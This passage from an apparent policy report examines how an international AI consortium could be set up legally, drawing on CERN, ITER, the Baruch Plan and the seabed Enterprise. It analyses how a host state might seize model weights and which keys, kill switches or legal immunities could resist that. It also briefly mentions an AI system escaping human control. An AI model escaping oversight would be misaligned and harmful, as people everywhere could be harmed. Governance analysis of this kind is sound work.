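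Israel had not yet joined the UN in April 1949, so the judges also had to decide whether a non-member could ignore the UN's legal personality. They held that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create a legal person that non-members also had to recognise. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI could not rely on that reasoning against China. Non-member states often accept an organisation's legal status by dealing with it, but a rival AI power could refuse and might have reason to.

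Modern treaties grant legal personality explicitly. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), gives ITER two kinds of personality. Personality under international law lets it make agreements with states, and personality under each member's law lets it sign contracts, own property, obtain licences and go to court. An international AI consortium would need the first kind to sign a host agreement with the United States and the second to buy chips from Nvidia.

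### Immunity around a dangerous laboratory

Without immunity, a judge in the host state could freeze the developer's bank account or order it to hand over its research, giving one member control of what belonged to all of them. CERN's treaty with Switzerland, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), guards against this by barring Swiss officials from entering the laboratory without the director-general's consent and any public authority from searching or confiscating its property. A later treaty covering the other members, which appears in the UK Government's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), rules out seizure by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action.

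As an exception, the protocol lets officials assume they have consent if a fire or other disaster requires prompt action and they cannot reach the director-general in time. This exception would work badly for AI because, unlike a fire, a training run that had gone wrong might be apparent only to the people inside the laboratory, who could deny that there was any disaster.

Hosting CERN also requires less trust than hosting an AI laboratory would. The French senator Taittinger (1972) pointed out in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* that CERN does no military work and publishes its results. MAGIC would want its premises to be just as closed to the host state, while keeping its research secret.

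The hosts still need some control over radiation. CERN's machines cross the French–Swiss border, and for decades each country supervised its own side under separate agreements. CERN (2010) asked its governing council to approve a single system for the whole site. Under this system, CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities certify that the rules protect people to the same standard as national law. The three parties meet at least twice a year. Inspectors visit on agreed dates, and more often if necessary. CERN must respond to their requests and report significant incidents immediately. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), by ASN, then the French nuclear safety regulator, describes the agreement as the first common legal basis for the two countries' control of CERN. The agreement took effect in September 2011, according to ASN's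 *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011).

The agreement gives inspectors no power to fine CERN. Either host may take measures to protect its own security, which can include asking CERN to suspend its machines. Disputes between CERN and a host about the agreement can go to the president of CERN's council and then to a single arbitrator.

ITER accepts much more outside control. The ITER agreement requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and protection against malicious acts. Under the agreement, the immunities of ITER and its staff do not reduce their duty to comply. The ITER Council, where the members vote, cannot decide safety and licensing matters without the consent of Euratom, the European atomic energy body that is formally the host party. CERN is not a "basic nuclear installation", the French legal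 category to which ITER belongs, according to *Licensing procedure for LHC*, a CERN presentation (Roy, 2007).

An AI developer under the CERN system would write its own rules, and outsiders would check them. Under the ITER system, it would need a host with a good AI safety law and a regulator able to apply it. The ITER system is safer if the regulator is competent and honest, but it lets the host stop a project that belongs to all the members. France, which hosts ITER, has a special claim to that power because a radiation leak would first harm people living near the reactor. An AI system that escaped human control could harm people anywhere, so the host of an AI laboratory would have a weaker claim to be its only regulator. The members could instead have a separate inspectorate regulate the laboratory and the host enforce its decisions.

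### How the French regulator held up ITER

France authorised ITER's construction in 2012, and a year later ASN set several "hold points", stages that ITER could not pass without approval. In February 2021 ITER asked to pass the third, which concerned the assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will contain the fusion reaction. ASN had a year to decide.

A week before the deadline, ASN wrote to ITER's director-general that it would not lift the hold (*Iter INB no 174*, 2022). ASN explained in its annual report that ITER's file was not good enough. The first sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the machine's centre, had arrived with the wrong dimensions. ASN also wanted better evidence about the building's strength and the protection of workers and the public from radiation, and asked for a new file with the finished design.

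Writing as ITER's head of safety, Perrier (2022) explained in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that the decision prevented ITER from welding the first two vessel sections together, a step ITER considered irreversible. Other assembly continued, and ITER lowered the first section into place that May. Perrier said the hold had not yet affected the schedule.

Late in 2022 ITER announced a further delay because of defects in the vessel sections and corrosion in the thermal shields around them. Manufacturing faults thus caused much of the delay. ASN's refusal may have prevented a longer one, because the section already in the pit needed repairs that would probably have been harder if ITER had welded it to its neighbour.

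ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), later counted renewed trust with the regulator among the project's successful reforms. In April 2026 ASN's successor also exempted the vessel from pressure-equipment rules derived from ordinary nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Magnetic forces strain the vessel far more than pressure does. The regulator still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture. By the end of July ITER had installed six of the vessel's nine sections, and ITER (2026) expects to place the last in 2027.

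ITER's compliance with the French regulator is good evidence that an international laboratory can obey a national regulator even when doing so is expensive. But France wanted ITER to succeed and had no competing machine of its own, whereas an American regulator might be supervising an AI developer whose work American companies would like to take over.

Hold points would suit AI well. A regulator could require the developer to stop and get approval before connecting a model to the internet, letting it write code for its successor, or releasing its weights. Each of these steps is hard to reverse, whereas the developer can pause an ordinary training run and resume it later.

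### Who pays for an accident

Immunity can leave victims with no way to obtain compensation. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity from their lawsuit.

Other organisations have less protection in American courts. Farmers and fishermen in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to businesses, over a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that a 1945 law gives such organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which means they can be sued over their commercial activities in the United States. The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts found that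 the conduct behind their claim had taken place mainly in India.

An AI developer that sold access to its models from an American data centre would find it harder to make that argument. Its founders could avoid the problem by writing fuller immunity into the treaty, as the UN's members did. They could also choose a middle course like that of the UN seabed treaty, which lets claimants sue the Enterprise, its planned mining company, in national courts but forbids governments to seize the company's property.

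When an international organisation claims immunity, European judges consider whether the claimant has another way to pursue the claim. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two computer programmers claimed that they had become employees of the European Space Agency, and German courts dismissed the case because the agency was immune. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the dismissal, partly because the programmers could have gone to the agency's own appeals board. In 2013, the same court upheld the UN's immunity in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, although the victims' families had no such alternative. A new AI organisation should not count on being treated as generously as the UN. CERN's protocol is a better model because it requires arbitration clauses in contracts and a fair procedure for people whom CERN has harmed.

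A successful claim is worth little if the organisation has no money. The International Tin Council, which 22 states and the European Economic Community ran from London, bought tin to keep the price up. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued its members, but in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the council was a separate legal person and that its members were not liable for its debts. The creditors settled for £182.5 million, a fraction of what they had claimed.

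Under the ITER agreement, members are also not liable for what ITER does. If the damage exceeds ITER's budget and insurance, they must discuss how to raise more money, but any one of them can veto an increase. Switzerland and France have also disclaimed international responsibility for CERN's actions on their territory. If an AI treaty combined these clauses with full immunity, the victims of an accident might be unable to recover anything from the developer, its members or its host.

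The UN's International Law Commission tried to fill such gaps in 2011 with its articles on the responsibility of international organisations. An organisation that breaks international law must make full reparation, and its members should give it the means to do so under its own rules. Members are themselves responsible if they accept responsibility, lead the victim to rely on them, or use the organisation to evade their own obligations. Voting for a decision under the organisation's rules does not by itself make a member responsible, so the United States would not be responsible merely because it held 52 per cent of the shares. The articles are not a treaty, and the commission admitted that some of them were based on little practice.

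Space law offers victims stronger protection. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, whoever launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not they were careless. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention fails to pay within six months, the victim's government can demand the whole sum from any member that is also a party. A similar rule in an AI treaty would give every member a financial reason to watch the laboratory closely, but it would also discourage small countries from joining unless the treaty capped their share.

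### If Washington ordered access to the weights

Suppose the consortium's main data centre is in the United States and it has just trained its first AGI. The US government, citing national security, orders the staff to hand over a copy of the model weights, and the other members object.

The consortium's director-general would first refuse officials entry. Whether an American court upheld this refusal would depend on where the consortium's immunity came from. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects an organisation's property from search and confiscation, but it also lets the president limit or withdraw that protection by executive order. From 1983 to 2009, the police organisation Interpol had official status in the United States but no protection against searches. If the consortium relied on the 1945 law alone, the president could remove its immunity and demand the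 model weights on the same day.

A treaty that the Senate had approved and Congress had written into law would be harder to get around. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. The UN objected that this would violate its headquarters agreement with the United States. In 1988 a federal judge ruled for the mission because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement, and the government did not appeal. The case shows that American courts can protect an international body from its host, but only to a point, since Congress could have passed a clearer law.

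The host government might be able to inspect a model without overriding the consortium's immunities. CERN's agreement with Switzerland preserves the Swiss government's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) for the country's security, but the government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on how to protect CERN's interests. If the United States hosted the consortium, it would surely demand a similar clause, and could then argue that it had to examine the model in case it was dangerous. Stronger wording in the main treaty might not prevent this, since under the CERN protocol a host agreement prevails wherever the two conflict.

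The consortium could take the dispute to arbitration, but copying the weights would be much faster. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second:

(10¹² × 2 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

That is about 27 minutes. A tribunal could later award compensation, but nobody could be sure that the government had deleted every copy.

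#### The staff and the contractor

The host state's officials could also put pressure on the people who ran the data centre. The International Court of Justice held that an organisation can bring a claim for its staff even against their own country, and that staff should not have to depend on their own government for protection. CERN's protocol gives all CERN officials immunity for what they do in their work, although a state may deny its own citizens some other privileges, such as exemption from immigration rules and help getting home in a crisis.

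Immunity for the consortium's staff would not free an American engineer from every duty to the United States. Swiss employees of CERN can still face military service, apart from a short list of people whom CERN and the Swiss government agree to exempt. In a mobilisation, the director-general may ask for a delay in call-up. If the consortium's agreement with the United States had a similar clause, the government could draft the engineers who knew how to unlock the model.

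An organisation may also give way to pressure from its host state, as the UN did in the early 1950s. A US Senate committee investigated American employees of the UN for communist sympathies, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who had refused to answer its questions. The UN's tribunal later ordered compensation. The consortium could reduce this risk by requiring staff of more than one nationality to unlock a model or disable an alarm.

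Intelsat for AGI would have a further weakness because a private company would build its models. The company's employees and offices would have no immunity unless the treaty extended it to them. Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the models, which would support a claim for their return, but the host state's officials could still serve an order on the company.

The United States could also gain control without taking a copy of the weights. The ITER agreement does not require members to transfer technology in breach of their own export controls. A similar clause would let the United States forbid the transfer of the weights to the consortium's European data centres. If it then issued an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, the contractor would also have to shut out its foreign employees.

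#### Keys, switches and other sites

Physical protections would work even if the government ignored the law. If the founders split the decryption key and kept most of the parts abroad, an American court could not reach enough of them to unlock a stored model. The founders would lose this protection if they kept all the parts in the American data centre, even with staff from different countries guarding them. A running model would be exposed even with the parts abroad.

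A kill switch could stop the government from using the consortium's chips, but it would not erase a copy of a model that officials had already taken. The founders would have to act within minutes, before they could be sure what was happening. The treaty would also have to authorise the switch's use clearly. Without that permission, a foreign official who disabled an American data centre might be committing a crime under American law, and the US government might call it an attack.

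Keeping copies of the model in other countries would let the remaining members continue without the United States, but each additional host could seize its copy.

| Protection | Type | How the United States might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inviolable premises and property | Legal | Withdraw the immunity, pass a new law or use a security clause |
| Staff immunity | Legal | Draft or put pressure on American employees |
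| Arbitration and compensation | Legal | Copy the weights before the tribunal rules |
| Split key | Physical | Copy the model while it is running |
| Kill switch | Physical | Copy the weights first, or disconnect the switch |
| Copies abroad | Physical | Block the transfer before the copies leave |

The legal protections would mainly make seizure politically harder and give American officials grounds to refuse an order to carry it out. The physical protections would delay it, and the split key is the most valuable of them, provided that the consortium keeps its most dangerous models locked when it isn't using them.

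### What the AI proposals leave out

Forethought addresses the danger of seizure directly, but relies almost entirely on the split key and the kill switches, which its draft treaty omits. The draft also has no clause on legal personality, immunity or host agreements, so a host government that signed it as written would promise the other founders very little about how it would behave.

Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral location for MAGIC but do not discuss its legal personality, immunity or liability. A small host such as Singapore would be less likely than the United States to seize the models, but less able to resist a larger country that wanted them. Scientists who reveal secrets would also face prison under the MAGIC proposal, but an international organisation has no power to impose that penalty, so its members would have to make leaking a crime under their own laws. The Euratom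 treaty does this by requiring each member to treat a leak of Euratom's secrets as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and to prosecute when another member asks.

Under Belfield's partnership, an order to hand over the weights might be unnecessary, because American agencies would already be guarding the computers.

Forethought's treaty would be an interim arrangement, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The other founders could not safely leave immunity to the permanent treaty, because by then the host would already have the chips and the models. Under the ITER agreement, the depositary could not convene the first council meeting until every member had confirmed in writing that it had put the immunities into effect. An AI treaty could likewise forbid the consortium to install chips in any country that had not yet put the immunities into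 effect.

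## Earlier plans for an international monopoly: atomic energy and the seabed

Governments have twice negotiated seriously over giving an international body the exclusive right to carry out an activity. The United States proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946, and developing countries demanded one for deep-seabed mining in the 1970s. The atomic body was never created, and the seabed body has a staff of two and has never mined anything.

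### A monopoly on dangerous atomic work

In January 1946 the US secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to find a way to control atomic energy. The committee's consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned electricity producer, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The State Department published their plan in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

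*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered letting countries run their own atomic plants under international inspection, but rejected this on the grounds that inspectors alone could not police a rivalry between nations. A country with the right to mine and refine uranium would always be a few steps from building a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what its government intended. If only an international authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors could look for mines without having to judge intentions. The same reasoning supports giving one AI developer exclusive rights, since an inspector who found an unauthorised training run would not have to work out what the model was for.

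The consultants also doubted that able scientists would spend their careers checking other people's work. An authority that did its own research would attract better staff, who would be more likely to recognise a new route to a bomb.

Under the plan, only this Atomic Development Authority could obtain uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, or do research on atomic explosives. It would own or lease every useful deposit in the world and keep searching for new ones. Countries could do other atomic research and run reactors that the consultants considered safe, but the authority would license this work and help design the reactors.

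The line between safe and dangerous reactors depended partly on "denaturing", or mixing bomb material with a similar substance that was hard to separate from it. The consultants put too much faith in this. Within weeks, a panel of government scientists had to explain that denaturing would slow a bomb-maker down but not make the material permanently safe. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb using a grade of plutonium that the consultants might have thought harmless. The consultants had expected to make such mistakes, and wanted the authority to redraw the line as its research advanced.

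The authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory, and its government might seize them. The consultants proposed spreading the plants around the world, so that if one government seized its local plants, the others would be alarmed and would still have plants of their own. This protection relied on the delay between seizing a plant and making a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond. By contrast, a government that seized an AI data centre could copy a trained model in under an hour.

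### Sequence, inspection and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* kept the international authority, which would have "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities. It also called for "immediate, swift and sure" punishment of violators and suggested that individuals could face trial, as Nazi leaders had at Nuremberg (text in Evatt, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Under the plan, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

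Acheson thought the demand about the veto was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. The demand also gave the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the UN, a good reason to reject the plan.

The two governments also disagreed about who should act first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the United States offered to reduce its arsenal in stages, each after a further stage of international control took effect. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty requiring states to destroy all their atomic bombs within three months.

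Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet verify. The consultants recognized this problem and devoted the last section of their report to the transition, but under any timetable the United States would still know how to build a bomb.

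On 31 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and by early 1947 it had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. According to the introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against any particular clause, and stronger evidence that a country will not accept an international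 monopoly on a technology that its main rival already has and that it expects to have soon itself.

An AI treaty would face the same situation if one country were clearly ahead, which is one reason for the United States and China to stop together.

### The demand for a sole seabed miner

The seabed negotiations began in easier conditions, with no arms race and no working industry. They concerned the vast number of potato-sized lumps, called nodules, that lie on the deep ocean floor and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The richest known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, lies between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1970 the UN General Assembly voted 108 to none to declare the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind.

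The phrase left open who would do the mining. A 1969 UN study, quoted in the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the "Enterprise"* (2002), found it compatible with an international agency mining with its own staff, hiring contractors, forming joint ventures or issuing licences. The study estimated that mining might need around $100 million to start.

Industrial countries favoured licences. The United States proposed that an international authority license all seabed mining and collect royalties, most of which would go to developing countries. Britain wanted the authority to license governments, which would then choose the companies. France thought companies collecting nodules should only have to register.

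In 1971 thirteen Latin American and Caribbean countries proposed that an international authority do the seabed mining itself through a company called the Enterprise. It could form joint ventures with private firms, especially at first, but it would not license them to mine on their own. Trinidad and Tobago, which presented the proposal, argued that owners should take part in running their property. Peru complained that under the licensing plans, private companies would keep most of the benefits and administrative costs would reduce the royalties. Zambia pointed out that a right to mine was of little use to a country without capital or engineers.

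More than 31 states wanted an authority with broad powers of this kind, while about 25 preferred a regulator or licensing body. But the smaller group included most of the countries whose companies could build the mining machinery. Without them, the majority could not fund or equip the sole miner it wanted, even if it voted to create one.

In 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a compromise in which private and state-owned companies would mine alongside the Enterprise in a "parallel system". The industrial countries would help the Enterprise get started, and governments would review the system after a set period. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the negotiations, observed that many delegates still wanted an Enterprise that could become the "sole exploiter of seabed resources". Under Kissinger's proposal, the parallel system would continue if the review produced no agreement,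 so the industrial countries could block a monopoly by refusing to agree to it.

### The bargain of 1982

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the parallel system in 1982. It created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining in international waters and made the Enterprise its mining company. As in the MAGIC proposal, one organisation would both regulate an activity and take part in it, but the Enterprise would have competitors.

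The Convention used an ingenious method to keep good sites for the Enterprise. A company applying for a mining area had to propose one large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data. The Authority would then choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries, and the company would mine the other. If the parts were worth *a* and *b*, and the Authority always took the better one:

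value left to the company = the smaller of *a* and *b*

The company would therefore do best by making them equal. The Enterprise would get a surveyed site without paying for the survey, and the Authority would not need to know the minerals' value to get a fair share.

The Convention was also generous with money. Under the United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise*, member states had to provide enough to develop one mine and to process and sell its metals. They would lend half of it without interest and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the rest. Each state's share would follow its contribution to the UN budget, of which the United States then paid a quarter. If the first mine cost $1 billion, an American government that had joined would have owed:

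- an interest-free loan of $1 billion × ½ × ¼ = $125 million
- a guarantee of the same amount

The loan would have been largely a gift. If the Enterprise repaid it in one sum after 20 years, and the US government could borrow at 5 per cent, the cost to the government would be:

$125 million × (1 − 1/1.05²⁰) ≈ $78 million

Members had to hand over irrevocable promissory notes soon after the treaty took effect, so they could not easily back out later. But the statute provided no good way to make up for a large country staying out. If contributions fell short, the Authority's Assembly, in which every member had a vote, would have to agree by consensus on how to fill the gap.

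A private company with a mining contract also had to sell the Enterprise the equipment and know-how it needed, on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not buy them on the open market. This obligation would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The Enterprise would be exempt for up to ten years from the payments that private miners made to the Authority.

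A review conference would meet 15 years after commercial mining began. If it could not agree on changes within five years, three quarters of the member states could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three quarters had ratified them. Developing countries might then have voted to exclude private miners and give the Enterprise its monopoly after all.

### Why the United States refused

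President Reagan took office in 1981 and announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Convention. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, sets out the American objections. The president's envoy argued that the Enterprise's privileges would make private mining uncompetitive and drive companies into joint ventures with the Enterprise or developing countries, and that in some scenarios the Enterprise could gain a monopoly. Reagan also objected to compulsory sales of technology, limits on production, and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent.

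An organisation with free capital, surveyed sites and a right to buy its rivals' technology might eventually drive them out without any legal ban. The argument that the Enterprise could become a monopoly was therefore sound, although the fear was rather far-fetched in 1982, when the Enterprise had no money, ships or engineers. An AI consortium that began as one licensed developer among several could become a monopoly in the same way if governments gave it cheap chips and access to companies' research.

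Most other industrial countries signed the Convention but did not ratify it. Developing countries ratified it slowly, and by 1993 it was about to take effect with hardly any members able to pay for the Enterprise. Metal prices were also lower than early investors had hoped, and commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century. UN officials had been holding informal talks since 1990 on how to bring the industrial countries in.

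### The 1994 Agreement

The talks ended in July 1994 with a supplementary treaty, the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which the UN General Assembly adopted by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement overrides the 1982 text wherever the two conflict.

| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First operations | The Enterprise could mine by itself | It must begin with joint ventures |
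| Money | States pay for one mine through loans and guarantees | States have no duty to pay for any mine |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if necessary | The Enterprise must buy it on the open market or get it from partners; states promise to cooperate |
| Duties | Special privileges for the Enterprise | The same obligations as other miners |
| Reserved areas | No deadline for using them | The company that gave up the area may apply for it if the Enterprise does not do so in time |
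| Review conference | Could amend the rules without every member's consent | Abolished |

The deadline for reserved areas is 15 years from the date the Enterprise becomes independent or the area is set aside, whichever is later. A company that applies after the deadline must offer the Enterprise a place as its partner. Even before the deadline, the company has the first right to a joint venture in the area.

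The Agreement also changed how the Authority's Council votes. The Council has 36 members, including a group of four that represents the main consumers of the metals and another four that represents the largest investors in seabed mining. Any three members of either group can block most important decisions. The Agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, so the United States could have a permanent seat.

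Oxman concluded that the Agreement had "delayed and sharply confined" the Enterprise's role and had largely met the American objections. He hoped that the United States would join and that others would follow. Other countries did join, and by July 2025 the Convention had 169 member states as well as the European Union, according to the International Seabed Authority (2025). President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to prevent the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

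Other states had given up most of the Enterprise's advantages to satisfy a country that then did not join. They could not easily take the concessions back, because Britain, Germany, Japan and other industrial members had joined on the new terms.

Members applied the Agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the Convention itself took effect. The Convention's 12-year-old requirement to fund the Enterprise therefore ended before anyone had to pay, and the Enterprise never received the promissory notes.

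### The Enterprise today

A 1976 United Nations note estimated the Enterprise's administrative costs at about $2.8 million in its first year and $5.9 million in its third. But the Enterprise had no separate head for almost three decades after the Convention took effect, and relied on the Authority's secretariat to perform its limited functions. In 2023 the Authority's Council decided to create the post of interim director-general (International Seabed Authority, 2023). The Authority later appointed Eden Charles of Trinidad and Tobago, the country that had presented the original proposal in 1971.

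According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), the Enterprise consists of Charles and one research assistant. They follow metal markets, comment on draft mining rules, and look for partners. A partner would supply the money and technology, and the Enterprise would supply reserved areas. Charles presented a draft joint-venture agreement to mining companies in India in September 2025, and in May 2026 reported "very encouraging" discussions with one potential partner, though formal negotiations had not begun.

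Earlier approaches also failed. Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture in 2012 and later went bankrupt. Poland made an offer in 2018. The Enterprise has still not mined anything, and no one else has mined on a commercial scale in international waters.

The Enterprise cannot become independent until the Council either approves someone else's commercial mine or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. For a joint venture, the Council must also decide that it follows "sound commercial principles", which neither treaty defines. Some potential partners are waiting for the Authority to adopt rules for commercial mining, which its members have been negotiating for more than a decade, so the Enterprise may have no partner until then.

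Others are taking up the reserved areas. Developing countries may sponsor companies, including foreign-owned ones, to use areas the Enterprise does not want. In September 2025 Impossible Metals Bahrain applied to explore some reserved areas, and Charles said the next day that he had no objection. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, gained access to reserved areas through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, so an arrangement meant to give poorer countries their own mining company has helped a company from a rich country find sites.

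### The United States goes outside the treaty

In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gives the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The Authority missed the deadline, and The Metals Company eventually turned to the United States.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters. The order relied on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as a temporary measure while the treaty negotiations continued. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days.

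The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, had moved the application forward but not announced a final decision by early November 2026. In August it published The Metals Company's combined request for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). The company expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

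Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that another company's application passed an early legal check in June. Edstrom (2026), in *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits*, reported in September that the government planned to start issuing permits within months.

The main resistance inside the United States concerns the environment and public consultation. NOAA plans to study the environmental effects of exploration (Stevenson, 2026, *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining*). On 30 September two conservation groups sued the agency for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application. They say that NOAA kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*).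 A victory could delay the licence, but their complaint rests on American law and would not make the United States obey the Convention.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Convention's rules on the seabed bind a country that has not joined. The United States treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Many members of the Convention reply that nearly every country has accepted the common heritage principle, so it now binds everyone. No court has settled the question, and the United States would probably not agree to let one hear a case about it.

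The Convention's members have more influence over The Metals Company than over the American government. The Convention forbids them to recognise anyone's title to minerals mined outside its rules. The company has depended on Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, for its mining ship and on a Japanese company for trial processing, and both countries are members. If those countries enforced the rule strictly, the company would have to find another ship and another smelter. That would be expensive but possible, because the United States could help to pay for both.

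The Enterprise could lose sites it has not yet visited. According to the International Seabed Authority's 2026 report, applications outside the treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the reserved areas, roughly the size of Austria. Charles calls this a very serious concern because the sites are almost all the Enterprise has to offer a partner. The Enterprise has no ships to guard them, and the treaty gives it no force to protect them.

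The test will not be complete until an American permit leads to mining. So far, though, a single holdout has attracted a company that had spent years working within the treaty, and the members have not imposed a penalty large enough to stop it.

### What carries over to AI

The seabed case shows the risk of making concessions to a powerful country before it has ratified a treaty. An AI treaty could make each concession take effect only once the country that asked for it had ratified. It would also need a stronger response to countries that refuse to join, because an unlicensed AI laboratory could create the danger the monopoly was meant to prevent, whereas an unlicensed mine only removes some of the seabed's nodules.

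Like the Enterprise, an AI consortium would also depend on governments paying what they had promised. Governments find it easier to promise money to a future organisation than to pay it, particularly when the first bill is years away. The consortium would need far more money than a seabed mine. If members divided the cost of a $1 trillion training run according to the Enterprise's original formula, the United States, which now pays 22 per cent of the UN budget, would have to lend $110 billion interest-free and guarantee another $110 billion in loans. It would be safer for the treaty to require members to pay at least the first few years' money before the ban on other developers took effect.

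States also agreed on the Enterprise long before seabed mining was profitable. This made agreement easier because few companies had anything to lose, but also meant that nobody depended on the Enterprise and few governments fought hard for it when the industrial countries wanted changes. A monopoly on superintelligence might face the same problem. Companies already earn money from today's AI, but nobody earns money from superintelligence. Governments could therefore promise to reserve superintelligence for a consortium, then weaken the consortium once they expected superintelligence to be profitable.

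The method of reserving half of each site would be harder to apply to AI. Nodules take millions of years to grow and stay in place, so a site that the Enterprise leaves alone for 20 years will still contain them. AI knowledge spreads between laboratories and soon goes out of date. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, as estimated earlier, a consortium that stood idle for two years would need 36 times as much computing power as its rivals to train an equally capable model. Governments could require companies to set aside chips instead, but chips also soon become obsolete.

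Uranium is a closer parallel to chips, because both are physical, and a weapon needs a lot of uranium just as a large model needs a lot of chips. The 1946 plan would have controlled the uranium supply from the mine onwards. But controlling the chip supply would do little to contain a model that had already leaked.

AI is also developing faster than seabed mining. Negotiators took 11 years to get from the first proposal for the Enterprise to the Convention, and another 12 to get the industrial countries' terms into the 1994 Agreement. Thirty-two years later, seabed miners are still waiting for commercial rules, though the delay has probably done little harm. An AI treaty negotiated at that speed would probably come into force long after the systems it was meant to reserve for the consortium had been built.

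The seabed negotiators also had no large industry to close. The 1994 Agreement gave special treatment to early investors whose governments certified that they had spent at least $30 million. OpenAI's computing power alone is worth about $53 billion by the estimate given earlier, which is hundreds of times as much even after inflation. The mining companies got their investments recognised and secured terms no worse than those of other early investors. AI companies would have much more to protect and much more money to protect it with, and giving one developer exclusive rights would require them to stop work they are already doing.

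## How and when the monopoly would end

The founders of an exclusive developer would have to decide how long its exclusive right should last. A government might agree to leave frontier AI to an international body for ten years, but not permanently. Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for deciding when the whole treaty could end. Their exit terms mostly cover a single member that wants to leave.

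An exclusive right could end on a fixed date, after a finding that the technology was safe, by a vote, or with a handover to private companies. It could also have no planned end.

| Ending | Example | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Intelsat for AGI: permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner | Member countries, by weighted vote | No rule |
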